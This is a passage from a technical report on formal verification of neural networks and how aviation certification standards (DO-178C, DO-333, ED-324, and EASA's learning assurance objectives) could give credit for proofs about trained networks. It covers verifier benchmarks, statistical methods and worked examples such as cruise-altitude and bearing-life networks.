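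ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. They also repaired the other half of the proof, that solutions are quick to check. The original proof used the counterexample itself as the solution to check, without showing that it could be written with a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange used a list of which ReLUs are active, since a computer can quickly solve the linear problem that remains.

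Verification is NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. Limiting the number of ReLUs helps, because the problem takes only polynomial time for any fixed number of them. NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many practical problems are far easier, but an applicant has no guarantee in advance that a complete tool will finish on a given network before the certification deadline.

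Proofs are harder to check than counterexamples. A counterexample is a single input, while the evidence that none exists may be a record of millions of cases, with no known way to keep it short in general. For now, accepting a positive verdict usually depends on trusting the tool, though Ladner and colleagues describe getting tools to output such evidence as a longer-term goal for the competition.

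### How large a network the tools can handle

VNN-COMP has compared verification tools every year since 2020. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the organisers run all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and nothing if it runs out of time. It loses 150 points for a wrong answer, and wrong answers occurred in both 2025 and 2026.

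α,β-CROWN won in both years. In 2025, it solved 2,575 problems in the main track, ahead of six other tools, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. They noted that the best tools were converging on its combination of linear bounds, branch and bound, and graphics processors. In 2026, with 13 tools and a larger set of problems, it solved 3,164 of 3,373. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had created it in two months with an AI coding tool.

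The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on some of the 2026 problems. Parameters are the weights and constants that training sets.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample found | Unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft components | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Taxiway steering | 203,000 | 4 | 59 | 1 | 0 |
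| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The tool solved every problem about VGG-16, the largest network in both years. It left more than a third of the problems about vision transformers unsolved, although these networks are about 2,000 times smaller. Some of the VGG-16 problems vary only a single pixel, so most of the network's ReLUs probably cannot switch between active and inactive. Transformers also contain operations that are harder to bound with straight lines than a ReLU.

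How hard a property is to prove depends largely on how many ReLU neurons remain undecided over the region. The Relusplitter problem set contains networks rewritten to compute exactly the same function with more undecided neurons, which makes the same property harder to prove.

The solved shares depend partly on how the problems were chosen, since competition participants could propose them. The proposers of the vision transformer and CIFAR-100 problems had removed the cases that basic CROWN could prove, so the tool's success rate on ordinary cases would be higher. The component-life problems have 400 to 800 inputs, but they are easier than that number suggests because the robustness properties vary only 2 to 16 inputs at a time.

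A less selective experiment used six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 robustness properties for each classifier, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per property. The verifier left 2,994 of the 60,000 properties undecided, or about 5%, and for one classifier it left 14% undecided. An applicant who needed a verdict on every property would have to plan for undecided ones.

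Much of the tools' ability to prove properties comes from branch and bound. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN without branch and bound. It proved 54 properties of the collision avoidance networks, while α,β-CROWN proved 139. The time limit was 116 seconds per property, though some of the same properties had originally taken days.

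Tools can readily prove properties of networks that take in a handful of numbers, such as a network for cruise altitude, often over wide ranges of inputs. They can also prove many properties of image networks with millions of parameters, but normally only for small changes to one image at a time.

### Proofs and probabilities

Some methods scale to larger networks by giving up certainty. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input many times, runs the network on each noisy copy, and returns the most common class. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the leading class has a probability p above ½. This majority answer then stays the same for any change to the input smaller than

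σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The formula is a theorem, but for a large network p normally has to come from sampling. If 1,000 noisy copies all give the same class, one can say with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of about 2.46σ. There remains a small chance that the samples were misleading and the true radius is smaller. The guarantee also applies to the majority answer and not to the network's answer on a single run, so the aircraft's computer would have to run the network many times for each input.

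NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, offers another statistical method, conformal prediction. This method uses a sample of inputs to set bounds that should contain the network's output for a new input with a chosen probability, provided the new input comes from the same distribution as the sample. Kaulen and colleagues note that it scales better to large networks but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

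The difference between sound verification and statistical methods matters most for rare faults. If a network violates a property on one millionth of a region, 1,000 random samples will miss the fault about 99.9% of the time. A sound verifier may run out of time on that region, but it will never report that the property holds there. A statistical method can, however small the chance, so it does not meet DO-333's definition of a formal analysis.

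## Whether DO-333 applies to a trained network

A frozen network is a formal model, because each of its operations has an exact mathematical definition. A sound proof about it therefore meets DO-333's definition of a formal analysis. Certification credit also requires an objective for the proof to satisfy, and one can argue that DO-333 provides none. The supplement only changes how an applicant may satisfy the objectives of DO-178C, and those objectives presuppose that people refine requirements into code, one level at a time. Nobody refines a requirement into a network's weights, because a training algorithm sets them.

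Only some of the objectives presuppose refinement by people, so this conclusion is too strong. The objective "Executable object code complies with high-level requirements" compares the finished program with what the engineers wanted, and that comparison is the same whether people or a training algorithm chose the network's weights. The objectives for low-level requirements and traceability do presuppose refinement by people, because they concern the steps between the high-level requirements and the code. The credit available for a proof therefore depends on whether the network counts as a low-level requirement, a data file, or something that needs its own standard.

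### The network as a low-level requirement

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) treats the trained network as a low-level requirement. The idea comes from DO-331, the supplement on model-based development, in which engineers express a design as an executable model and derive source code from it. In this scheme, developers train the network before software development begins, and the software team receives it as a finished design. A network can serve as a low-level requirement because it is a list of simple arithmetic operations that a programmer can code with little further information. The high-level requirements are written in ordinary sentences, as for any other software.

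DO-333 fits this scheme well. Suppose a high-level requirement forbids the cruise altitude function from recommending a flight level above the aircraft's ceiling. A reachability proof over the whole ODD could show that the network's output never exceeds that ceiling. This would show that the low-level requirement (the network) complies with the high-level one, and Table FM.A-4 lists such compliance as an objective. Dmitriev and colleagues suggest that applicants could meet most objectives for low-level requirements by running the trained model on test data, much as DO-331 allows simulation for other design models. A proof would be stronger evidence of compliance because it covers every input in the ODD.

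An applicant could earn credit for the compliance objective and still be unable to complete the certification, because the neighbouring objectives are harder to meet. Reviewers also have to check that low-level requirements are accurate, consistent and traceable, and engineers have to show that the tests cover them. Dmitriev and colleagues consider these tasks infeasible by traditional means when the requirements consist of weights that nobody can interpret. DO-333's substitute for structural coverage doesn't help much, since it needs a set of requirements that determines the output for every input. A requirement such as "never above the ceiling" doesn't determine which of the permitted flight levels the network should recommend.

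At level D, these difficulties do not arise because the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply. Only nine of DO-178C's 43 verification objectives apply, and Dmitriev and colleagues concluded that ordinary tests and reviews can satisfy all the relevant ones. The compliance objective that best suits a proof is among those that do not apply. A proof could still support the objectives that the object code complies with the high-level requirements and handles abnormal inputs, but it would save little work because the applicant has to run tests on the target computer anyway.

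### The weights as a parameter data item

DO-178C also has a category, called parameter data items, for files that change what a program does without changing its object code, such as configuration tables and databases. Weights seem to fit this category, since the loop that multiplies and adds stays the same whichever weights it reads.

The applicant has to show that the file is correct and complete, an objective that applies even at level D. This means verifying all object code behaviour that results from the file's contents. Dmitriev and colleagues reject this reading for neural networks because they consider the task impossible for a large network, though practical for small, simple sets of parameters.

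A proof can cover every input in the ODD, but it establishes only the property that someone wrote down, and "all the behaviour" is much more than a few properties. The reading is most plausible for a network that replaces something already fully specified. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft, is a good candidate because researchers have compressed its large lookup tables into networks. The original tables give the right advisory for each combination of inputs on a grid, so "correct and complete" could mean that the network agrees with the tables everywhere.

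Even there, the proofs so far cover only selected properties. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that Reluplex proved ten properties of early ACAS Xu networks, and that later researchers used reachability analysis to check that compression preserved the structure of the advisories. According to the paper, formal methods can give strong guarantees for such properties, but nobody had applied them to full agreement with the table across the whole grid. Engineers could check agreement at the grid points without a proof, by running the network on each one. They would need a proof for the inputs in between, but the table has no entries there, so someone must first decide what the correct advisory is.

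### A separate life cycle for the trained model

The third option is to take the trained model out of DO-178C. The joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International chose this for its new standard, to be published as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The standard adds a layer between the guidelines for aircraft systems and those for software. This layer covers the first half of the W-shaped process, up to verification of the trained model. Software engineers then implement the verified model under DO-178C, which does not change.

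A document called the machine learning model description links the two stages. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) explains that it is necessary because training software stores a network in its own internal form, along with settings that matter only for training. The description omits those settings and unambiguously defines every operation and the flow of data between operations. The implementation must then preserve that meaning.

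Under this arrangement, engineers who implement the description refine a precise specification into code, as DO-178C assumes. They could use DO-333 to earn credit for proving that the code multiplies each input by the specified weight and never reads beyond the end of an array, but this proof would not show that the network was trained well.

A proof that the recommended altitude stays below the ceiling is part of the model's own life cycle, so it would need credit under the new standard. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a 2023 presentation by Darren Cofer, now at Collins Aerospace, gives an early outline of the draft. In that outline, developers verify the trained model by showing that it has no unintended behaviour, under the headings of generalisation, stability and robustness. DO-333 would not govern proofs offered for these objectives, but an applicant could still sensibly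 follow its conditions on soundness, assumptions and the translation of requirements, because an authority would probably raise the same questions.

The draft does not settle how much certification credit such a proof should receive. According to Valot and colleagues, neither ED-324 nor EASA's guidance is meant to prescribe specific tools or methods. Applicants may submit proofs, but they have to persuade the authority to accept them case by case, as Airbus did before DO-333 existed.

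The standard's first issue will also have a narrow scope. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA based on the seventh draft, describes a scope limited to supervised learning, models that do not keep learning in service, and DAL C or below. If the safety assessment assigns a higher level, the applicant cannot use the standard.

### The standard and the European rules in December 2026

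ED-324 is late. The first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE opened its own consultation that August. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* working group page still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of December 31, 2026. Supporting documents, including one on use cases, are due in mid-2027.

The delay matters to EASA, which wanted the standard in time for its rulemaking task, RMT.0742. The task's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, present it as a response to the EU's AI Act. In November 2025, EASA published its first proposal, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. According to Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them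 by September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that EASA planned to issue it in 2026, but EASA had not done so by September.

In the meantime, applicants must rely on the concept paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that several manufacturers had applied for approval on that basis and that they expected the first formal approvals by the end of that year. They also list formal methods for neural networks among the techniques EASA is exploring as acceptable means of compliance. An applicant in Europe can therefore propose a proof today, but has no final standard to cite for it.

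### Two networks at level D

The FAA has made the most progress with Collins Aerospace's Recommended Cruise Level function, which suggests efficient cruise altitudes to the pilot. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computation. Collins chose this function because it has little potential for harm. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so the function is at DAL D.

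Collins began with a white paper for the FAA. It described the network's architecture and ODD, the training data and how the developers collected them, and the training process, including the tools. It also gave test results showing that the trained model met its requirements for accuracy and reliability. The FAA and Collins then agreed on a method of compliance, which the FAA recorded in an approved issue paper covering several of its equipment standards. The FAA did not relax its demands on the grounds that the network was only one part of a larger program.

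Bezzecchi and colleagues, including Cofer, mention no formal proof among this evidence. Collins had the expertise, having already studied formal methods for learning assurance in a joint project with EASA, but tests were enough at level D. Cofer had described a similar approach in 2023, in which the authority treats low-criticality software as a black box and mainly checks whether tests show that it meets its requirements. The issue paper is therefore a precedent for certifying a neural network, but not for giving credit to a proof about one.

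The other example is a research exercise that no authority has approved. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel applied DO-178C directly to a hypothetical runway sign classifier, a network that finds airport signs in images from an onboard camera. In the simplest version, software reads the sign aloud to the pilot, who can still see the sign, so a failure would have only minor effects.

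The researchers used 500 images from a flight simulator and about 50 real ones, mostly from videos of taxiing aircraft. They required an average precision above 95%, and the network exceeded 99% on the combined test set. They also tested it in poor light and on objects that had text but were not signs. When a sign was hard to see, the network passed if it detected the sign correctly or reported nothing. Peer reviewers checked the requirements, the data and how well the tests covered the requirements. The researchers concluded that an applicant could meet all eleven of the level D development and verification objectives they considered, again without a proof.

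One approach is to count the training images as part of the high-level requirements. This is a reasonable way to describe how developers specify a vision function, but it leaves little to prove, because the labels give the right answer only for those images. A verifier could prove that the answer stays the same for every image within a small distance of a training image, but the requirements do not include that property.

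In a follow-up, *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues raised the system to level C, for a version that could warn the crew or apply the brakes. They added a second network with a different architecture, trained by another developer on images from another simulator. A monitor suppresses the output if the networks disagree about the type of sign or if their position estimates overlap too little. The researchers argue that each network then needs to meet only the level D objectives and is therefore exempt from the objectives for low-level requirements.

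This approach avoids the objectives for which a proof would be most useful. It depends on the two networks rarely making the same mistake, which is hard to establish when both learned from simulated airports. EASA may also be less receptive to it, since, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency does not lower a network's assurance level merely because the network is part of a larger system.

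### What the FAA wants to know about a model

The FAA has reservations about ED-324 because the draft focuses on the development process, while the FAA would rather evaluate the finished model. In meetings with industry, the agency described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to turn these into requirements for each system and to provide evidence that the deployed system meets them. The first two columns of the table below summarise the list given by Bezzecchi and colleagues. The third is based on what robustness and reachability proofs can establish.

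| Characteristic | Meaning | What a proof could contribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Precision | How closely outputs match the expected outputs in the data | Little, since running the model on the data gives the answer |
| Behaviour | The model's outputs, both inside and outside the ODD | Limits on the output over a whole region |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error in use | An upper limit, if the correct output is known throughout the region |
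| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good the output is | Nothing direct |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when an input changes | A guaranteed limit on the change |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid input values | Nothing direct, since this concerns the data |

Sensitivity is the closest match, because a local robustness proof bounds the same quantity. The entry for behaviour needs some care, because the FAA calls an output unintended if the input lies outside the ODD, whereas structural coverage analysis looks for unwanted functions that permitted inputs could trigger. Cofer uses "unintended" in this wider sense, and includes a network's response to inputs between its training examples. An applicant who offers a proof of "no unintended behaviour" should therefore state which inputs it covers.

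Two recent reports for the FAA consider approaches beyond DO-178C. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) reviews methods for verifying AI in aircraft. It recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, and more research on real-time monitoring. It also examines run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches a complex function in flight and a simpler function can take over.

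In the other report, *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (July 2026), Paul, Prince and colleagues try an alternative to fixed lists of objectives. They build an argument from three "overarching properties". Intent means the specified behaviour is what the aircraft needs, correctness means the product behaves as specified, and innocuity means anything else in the product does no unacceptable harm. Their example is a hypothetical camera system that lines the aircraft up with the centre of the runway after touchdown.

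A proof could earn credit more easily under this scheme. It would have to support a premise in the applicant's argument, whether or not DO-178C had a suitable objective. However, the applicant would have to defend the whole argument, which is much harder than satisfying a list of objectives. The FAA and NASA are considering the overarching properties as a basis for an alternative means of compliance, but the report is not FAA policy.

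### Proofs at levels A and B

DO-333 is most useful for software at levels A and B, which needs the most verification. The first rules for neural networks exclude those levels, so regulators seem to have allowed networks only where there is little other verification for proofs to replace.

The mismatch lies mainly between levels D and C, since the objectives for low-level requirements start at level C and level B adds only a few more. Levels A and B also require more independent checking and stricter coverage. Replacing coverage tests with a proof saves a lot of work for conventional code, where stricter coverage means many more tests, but almost none for a network, where full coverage is very easy to reach. Both the draft standard and EASA's guidance allow networks at level C, so applicants could try to earn credit for proofs there without waiting for rules on levels A and B.

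The better reason to want proofs at levels A and B is that tests can miss rare faults. A missed fault may be tolerable in a function that suggests cruise altitudes, but not in one whose failure could destroy the aircraft.

Cofer argued in 2023 that authorities should allow some networks at every level up to A. He would limit them to a "simple" ODD, with a few sensor inputs that each have a minimum and a maximum, which rules out images. The applicant would follow the full learning assurance process and also justify the claim that the network has no unintended behaviour. That justification could use formal methods, conventional mathematical reasoning, or training and test data dense enough to leave few gaps. In many of these applications a conventional alternative exists, and developers use a network only to save memory or computing time.

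For example, Cofer and two colleagues used the verifier Marabou to analyse a collision avoidance network from Boeing. They found that the aircraft always turned away from another one flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away. They also found that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance, which was unintended. A certification process should catch this kind of fault, but engineers have to think of the right property to check, because the first result alone would have been reassuring.

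Regulators are waiting partly because they want more experience with machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues cite limited operational experience, along with the lack of accepted methods, as a reason EASA excludes levels A and B. The FAA also prefers to start with narrow functions of low criticality and learn from them. SAE International and EUROCAE say the limit at level C guards against the uncertainties of a new technology, and the committee has not agreed on guidance for higher levels.

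The Aerospace Industries Association's *AIA Policy Statement on AI/ML for Aviation* argues that regulators should judge AI by its role in the overall system, using the same risk-based principles as for other aircraft technology. On that view, a blanket exclusion at levels A and B is hard to defend for a five-input network that reproduces an existing table.

Cofer's proposal addresses the complaint about missing techniques better than the one about missing experience. For a small network with numerical inputs, a verifier can often settle a precisely stated property over the whole ODD. It cannot establish whether the engineers chose the right properties, or whether the ODD matches the conditions that aircraft meet in service. Experience at level C would help answer both questions, but only if applicants offer proofs and authorities assess them. The level D approval of the Recommended Cruise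 Level function gave the FAA no practice in assessing such proofs.

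## Learning assurance objectives that a proof can satisfy

In Europe, an applicant who wants credit for a proof about a trained network has to match the proof to an objective in the second issue of EASA's concept paper. EASA accepted comments on a third issue until August 12, 2026, and its consultation page still lists that issue as proposed.

The DA objectives cover planning and requirements, DM covers data management, LM covers training and verifying the model, and IMP covers its implementation. Under many of the objectives, EASA adds an "anticipated means of compliance", which describes evidence it expects to find suitable. EASA warns that the paper is not definitive guidance and does not guarantee approval, but these notes are the best available indication of which proofs it would accept. Formal methods appear in the notes for only two objectives, LM-13 on robustness and IMP-06 on converting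 the model for the aircraft.

### Three meanings of "robustness"

Researchers who verify networks, software engineers who follow DO-178C, and EASA each mean something different by "robustness". One example is the cruise altitude network, for an aircraft that weighs 60 tonnes.

In the verification literature, the network is robust if its recommendation barely changes when the measured weight goes from 60.0 to 60.1 tonnes. In DO-178C, robustness concerns abnormal inputs, so engineers would check what the software does when a faulty sensor reports a weight of −5 tonnes. EASA uses the word for acceptable behaviour in adverse conditions. These include permitted but unusual inputs, such as a very heavy aircraft on an extremely hot day, as well as inputs outside the ODD.

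EASA calls the first meaning "stability", so a local robustness proof mainly supports the stability objective, despite its name. An applicant who overlooks this could offer a sound proof for the wrong objective.

Cofer distinguishes generalisation, stability and robustness by where the inputs lie. Generalisation concerns inputs between the training points, stability concerns small disturbances around those points, and robustness concerns inputs near the boundary of the ODD. EASA's robustness objective is broader. In *MLEAP*, the summary of a research project for EASA that ended in May 2024, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues note that EASA's sense of the word covers edge cases, outliers and adversarial inputs, and that ISO/IEC standards can define it differently. For images, they also distinguish changes to pixels from changes to objects or to a whole scene.

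EASA lists adversarial inputs under robustness, but they also concern stability because they are often made by changing an input slightly to mislead a network. A local robustness proof can therefore contribute to both objectives. This overlap may be why EASA mentions formal methods under robustness but not under stability, where they fit better.

### The objectives compared

The verdicts below follow from the wording of each objective and from what robustness and reachability proofs can establish about a network.

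| Objective | What the applicant must show | Can a proof satisfy it? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DM-07 | The data meet their quality requirements | No | It concerns the data, and a proof concerns the network |
| LM-04 | A numerical generalisation bound | In part | A proof gives a bound only if the correct output is known throughout the ODD |
| LM-09 | Performance on the test data | No | Running the network gives the answer |
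| LM-10 | The trained model meets its requirements | In part | Some requirements can be written as formulas and others cannot |
| LM-11 | The learning algorithm is stable | No | A proof covers one frozen network, not the training process |
| LM-12 | The trained model is stable over the whole ODD | Fully or in part | Fully if the proof covers the whole ODD, in part if it covers regions around test points |
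| LM-13 | The trained model is robust in adverse conditions | In part | Some adverse conditions have no mathematical description |
| LM-14 | The test data bear out the generalisation bound | No | EASA asks for a check against test data |
| LM-16 | Verification of the trained model is complete | In part | A proof can supply the coverage needed for stability, but not the other checks |
| IMP-06 | Conversion has not harmed the model's properties | Possibly fully | The proof would have to cover every step of the conversion |
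| IMP-08 | Performance of the inference model on the test data | No | Running the model gives the answer |
| IMP-09 | The inference model is stable | Fully or in part | As for LM-12, if the proof applies to the inference model |
| IMP-10 | The inference model is robust in adverse conditions | In part | As for LM-13 |
| IMP-11 | The integrated model meets its requirements | No | EASA considers tests necessary |

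### Data quality

The applicant first sets data quality requirements (objective DA-04), then verifies that the data meet them (DM-07). Among other things, the data must be accurate, complete, representative and traceable to their source, and the test data must be independent of the training data.

EASA suggests checking a data set's completeness by dividing the ODD into small boxes and counting the data points in each. With five parameters and ten intervals per parameter, there are 100,000 boxes, which a large data set could fill. With 20 parameters there are 10²⁰, and nearly all of them would be empty. Engineers then have to judge which empty boxes matter.

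Galibert and colleagues tested several methods for assessing the completeness and representativeness of data. They found that no method was enough on its own and that all of them gave imprecise information that needed expert analysis. A proof about the network does not help with this assessment, because a verifier does not examine the training data. It could prove a network stable even if the developers had trained it only on summer flights.

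### Generalisation bounds

Objective LM-04 requires "quantifiable generalisation bounds". Let E_in be the model's average error on the training data and E_out its expected error in operation. A generalisation bound is a statement of the form

P( |E_out − E_in| < γ ) > 1 − η,

where γ is the largest acceptable gap and η is the chance that the data set was unrepresentative enough to break the bound. The chance comes from drawing the training data at random, and a different draw would produce a different network.

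One classical bound depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d of the family of models. This is the largest number of examples for which the family can reproduce every possible way of labelling them. In the form that EASA gives, for n training examples,

γ = √( [ d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/η) ] / n ).

Suppose d is 10,000, which is modest for a neural network, n is one million and η is 0.001. The formula gives γ ≈ 0.23, so a network with a 1% error rate in training could have an error rate of 24% in operation. Reducing γ to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion examples. EASA acknowledges that bounds for large models are often too loose to be useful without an unreasonable amount of data. Other bounds estimate complexity from the size of a network's weights, but Galibert and colleagues report that some of these measures are negatively correlated with generalisation, so a network with a better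 score can perform worse on new data.

EASA suggests using test data in the meantime. If the developers freeze the network before testing it, its complexity no longer matters. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, then gives the number of independent test examples needed to bring the error rate on the test data within γ of the operational one:

n = ln(2/η) / (2γ²).

For η = 0.001, this is about 38,000 examples when γ = 0.01 and 3.8 million when γ = 0.001. The result holds only if the test examples come from the same distribution as the inputs in service and nobody used them to choose the network. EASA warns that developers who retrain after a disappointing test may need a new test set.

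These bounds are theorems, but they don't limit the error on any particular input. A reachability proof can bound the network's error at every input in the ODD. If that bound is e, the average error in training and the expected error in operation both lie between 0 and e, so the gap between them is at most e. This holds with certainty for any distribution of inputs within the ODD.

A proof of this kind would meet LM-04 without a probabilistic argument, but it requires knowing the correct output at every input. Engineers might know this for a network that replaces an existing calculation or table, but not when nobody could write the function down and the network had to be trained on examples instead. The applicant would still have to check the bound against the test data under LM-14, which should be easy if the proof is right.

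### Performance and requirements

LM-09 requires the applicant to measure the trained model's performance on the test data and pass the result to the safety assessment, so a proof cannot satisfy it.

LM-10 is more promising. It calls for "requirements-based verification" of the trained model and does not mention tests, although EASA recommends them. A proof would be good evidence for a requirement such as "never recommend a flight level above the ceiling". It would be of little use for "95% of recommendations are within 1,000 feet of the most efficient altitude", which depends on how often each input occurs. Most networks will have requirements of both kinds, so an applicant could use proofs for some and tests for the rest, as DO-333 allows for conventional software.

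Under LM-02 in EASA's concept paper, the applicant sets the expected performance and the acceptable levels for stability and robustness, and EASA prescribes no figure. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* is inconsistent on this point. It says EASA's guidelines require 100% correct outputs across a discretised ODD, but elsewhere describes a method that achieves this as exceeding the guidelines. The second description fits the concept paper better.

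LM-11 also concerns stability, but of the learning algorithm. Developers change a few training examples, or start from different random weights, and check that training still produces a similar network. A proof about one set of weights does not apply to the weights from another training run, so it cannot help satisfy LM-11.

### Stability over the whole ODD

LM-12 requires the applicant to verify the trained model's stability, "covering the whole AI/ML constituent ODD". LM-16, the check that the verification is complete, repeats this condition. The disturbances are fluctuations in the input data, such as sensor noise. Under LM-02, their size should be representative of the ODD, so an applicant can't choose a radius just because it is small enough for the verifier to succeed. For example, if the weight estimate can be wrong by 500 kilograms, a proof that covers changes of only 5 kilograms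 is not enough.

As a formula, the objective becomes

for all x and x′ in the ODD, if |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| ≤ εᵢ for every input i, then |N(x) − N(x′)| ≤ δ.

Each input has its own εᵢ because the sensors differ in accuracy. Local robustness fixes one of the two points, x₀, but here both vary, so a verifier has to compare two copies of the network, which together have twice as many inputs and neurons.

A proof can establish this formula for continuous inputs, which no finite set of tests can do. However, EASA suggests "verification cases" as evidence, including nominal inputs, singular points, edge cases and corner cases, which suggests that it would accept a well-chosen set of tests, at least for now. A proof would then be stronger than EASA requires, but it would help the applicant by replacing those tests and ending any argument about whether there were enough of them.

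LM-16 sets a lower coverage standard for performance evaluations, which have to cover all pairs of ODD parameters. Dividing the cruise altitude network's weight, temperature and wind into ten intervals each gives 300 combinations of two intervals from different parameters. Engineers can cover them all with 100 well-chosen tests, because each test covers three combinations. Covering every combination of three intervals would take 1,000 tests, and even then there would be gaps between the tested values.

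The formula also causes problems when the output is a category. Suppose a collision avoidance network advises either "turn left" or "turn right", and the ODD is a continuous range of positions. The advice has to switch somewhere in that range, and two positions on either side of the switch can be arbitrarily close together. The advice therefore cannot be stable over the whole ODD, however good the network is. A verifier would report counterexamples along the entire boundary, and retraining would move them but not eliminate them.

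The applicant can address this in two ways. Engineers could apply the formula to the numerical scores that determine the network's advice, since these change continuously. Or they could specify which switches in advice are acceptable, such as between a weak and a strong left turn, and prove that no others occur within the sensor's margin of error. Either choice changes the requirement, so someone has to justify the change.

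### Robustness in adverse conditions

For LM-13, EASA expects test cases for singular points and edge or corner cases inside the ODD (such as snow or fog for a camera), for inputs outside the ODD, and for adversarial cases. Adversarial cases do not come from any requirement but may disrupt the network's expected behaviour.

A proof can cover corner cases if the inputs are numbers. For the cruise altitude network, engineers could prove that the recommendation stays below the ceiling whenever weight and temperature are both within 5% of their upper limits. They could do the same for a region just outside the ODD. This would be a useful additional safeguard, but the requirements must also provide for detecting such inputs in service. A verifier cannot check a condition such as fog until someone defines it as a set of input values, which is a problem for most camera networks.

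EASA calls formal methods a promising means of compliance with LM-13, but adds that they appear limited to local evaluations in current research. That assessment is now too pessimistic for networks with only a few inputs, since verifiers can often handle wide input ranges for these networks, but it remains fair for image networks.

In the use that EASA describes in most detail, an optimisation tool searches for inputs that mislead the network. Developers then add these inputs to the training data and retrain. This may well improve the network, but the search earns no credit as a proof because it can miss faults. Retraining also changes the weights, so engineers have to repeat any proofs they have already completed.

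EASA expected the MLEAP project to refine its suggestions for LM-13 and for the matching objective on the inference model, IMP-10. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the French company Numalis carried out the project, and one of its three tasks was to recommend ways of verifying robustness and stability. A project presentation published by EASA describes Numalis as a supplier of formal methods for AI systems and as the editor of an ISO/IEC standard on AI robustness. Numalis therefore knows the subject well but also has a commercial interest in how much formal analysis regulators ask for.

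The project's choice of applications limits how widely its experience with formal tools applies. Galibert and colleagues describe one network that transcribes air traffic controllers' speech, one that finds damage in photographs of aircraft, and several that reproduce the ACAS Xu collision avoidance tables. The first two have statistical targets, a word error rate of 10% for speech and an accuracy of 95% for damage. Only the ACAS Xu networks have both a small number of numerical inputs and a known correct answer, the conditions that best suit a proof.

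### The inference model

After conversion, the applicant has to evaluate performance, stability and robustness again on the inference model (IMP-08 to IMP-10). IMP-06 requires evidence that the conversion has not harmed the model's properties, and EASA expects this to require specific verification methods, such as formal methods. This is EASA's strongest endorsement of formal methods in the learning assurance objectives.

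An applicant could prove stability directly on the inference model or carry over a proof from the trained model. To carry it over, suppose the conversion changes the output by at most r at any input. If two nearby inputs give outputs within δ of each other in the trained model, then their outputs in the inference model are within

δ + 2r,

because each of the two outputs may have shifted by r. EASA already requires the applicant to set a tolerance for such differences (IMP-01). However, a tolerance that engineers have checked only on the test data does not provide an r that holds everywhere.

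Proof cannot replace testing under IMP-11. EASA considers requirements-based tests necessary once engineers have integrated the model, both on the target platform and with its sensors. DO-333 also requires tests on the target hardware.

### The bearing-life network

EASA and Collins Aerospace tried formal methods on several of these objectives in a joint project called ForMuLA (Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance). According to EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a summary of the April 2023 report, formal methods can help assess a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. The report does not recommend a particular tool.

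The test case was a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings in aircraft equipment. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground to decide when to replace a bearing. The network does not control anything in flight, but a large overestimate could leave a worn bearing in service.

Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024) analysed such a network in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*. It is a deep convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at many positions in its input. The input is a time window of successive values of several condition indicators, which are measures of wear computed from sensor data. The versions in the VNN-COMP competition have at least 400 inputs.

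The researchers wrote the requirements as mathematical properties, including stability and monotonicity. They use "stability" in the aviation sense and point out that it means something else in control theory. For a test point a, with only a chosen set of inputs allowed to vary, stability has the form

if |xᵢ − aᵢ| ≤ ε for each chosen input i, then |N(x) − N(a)| ≤ δ.

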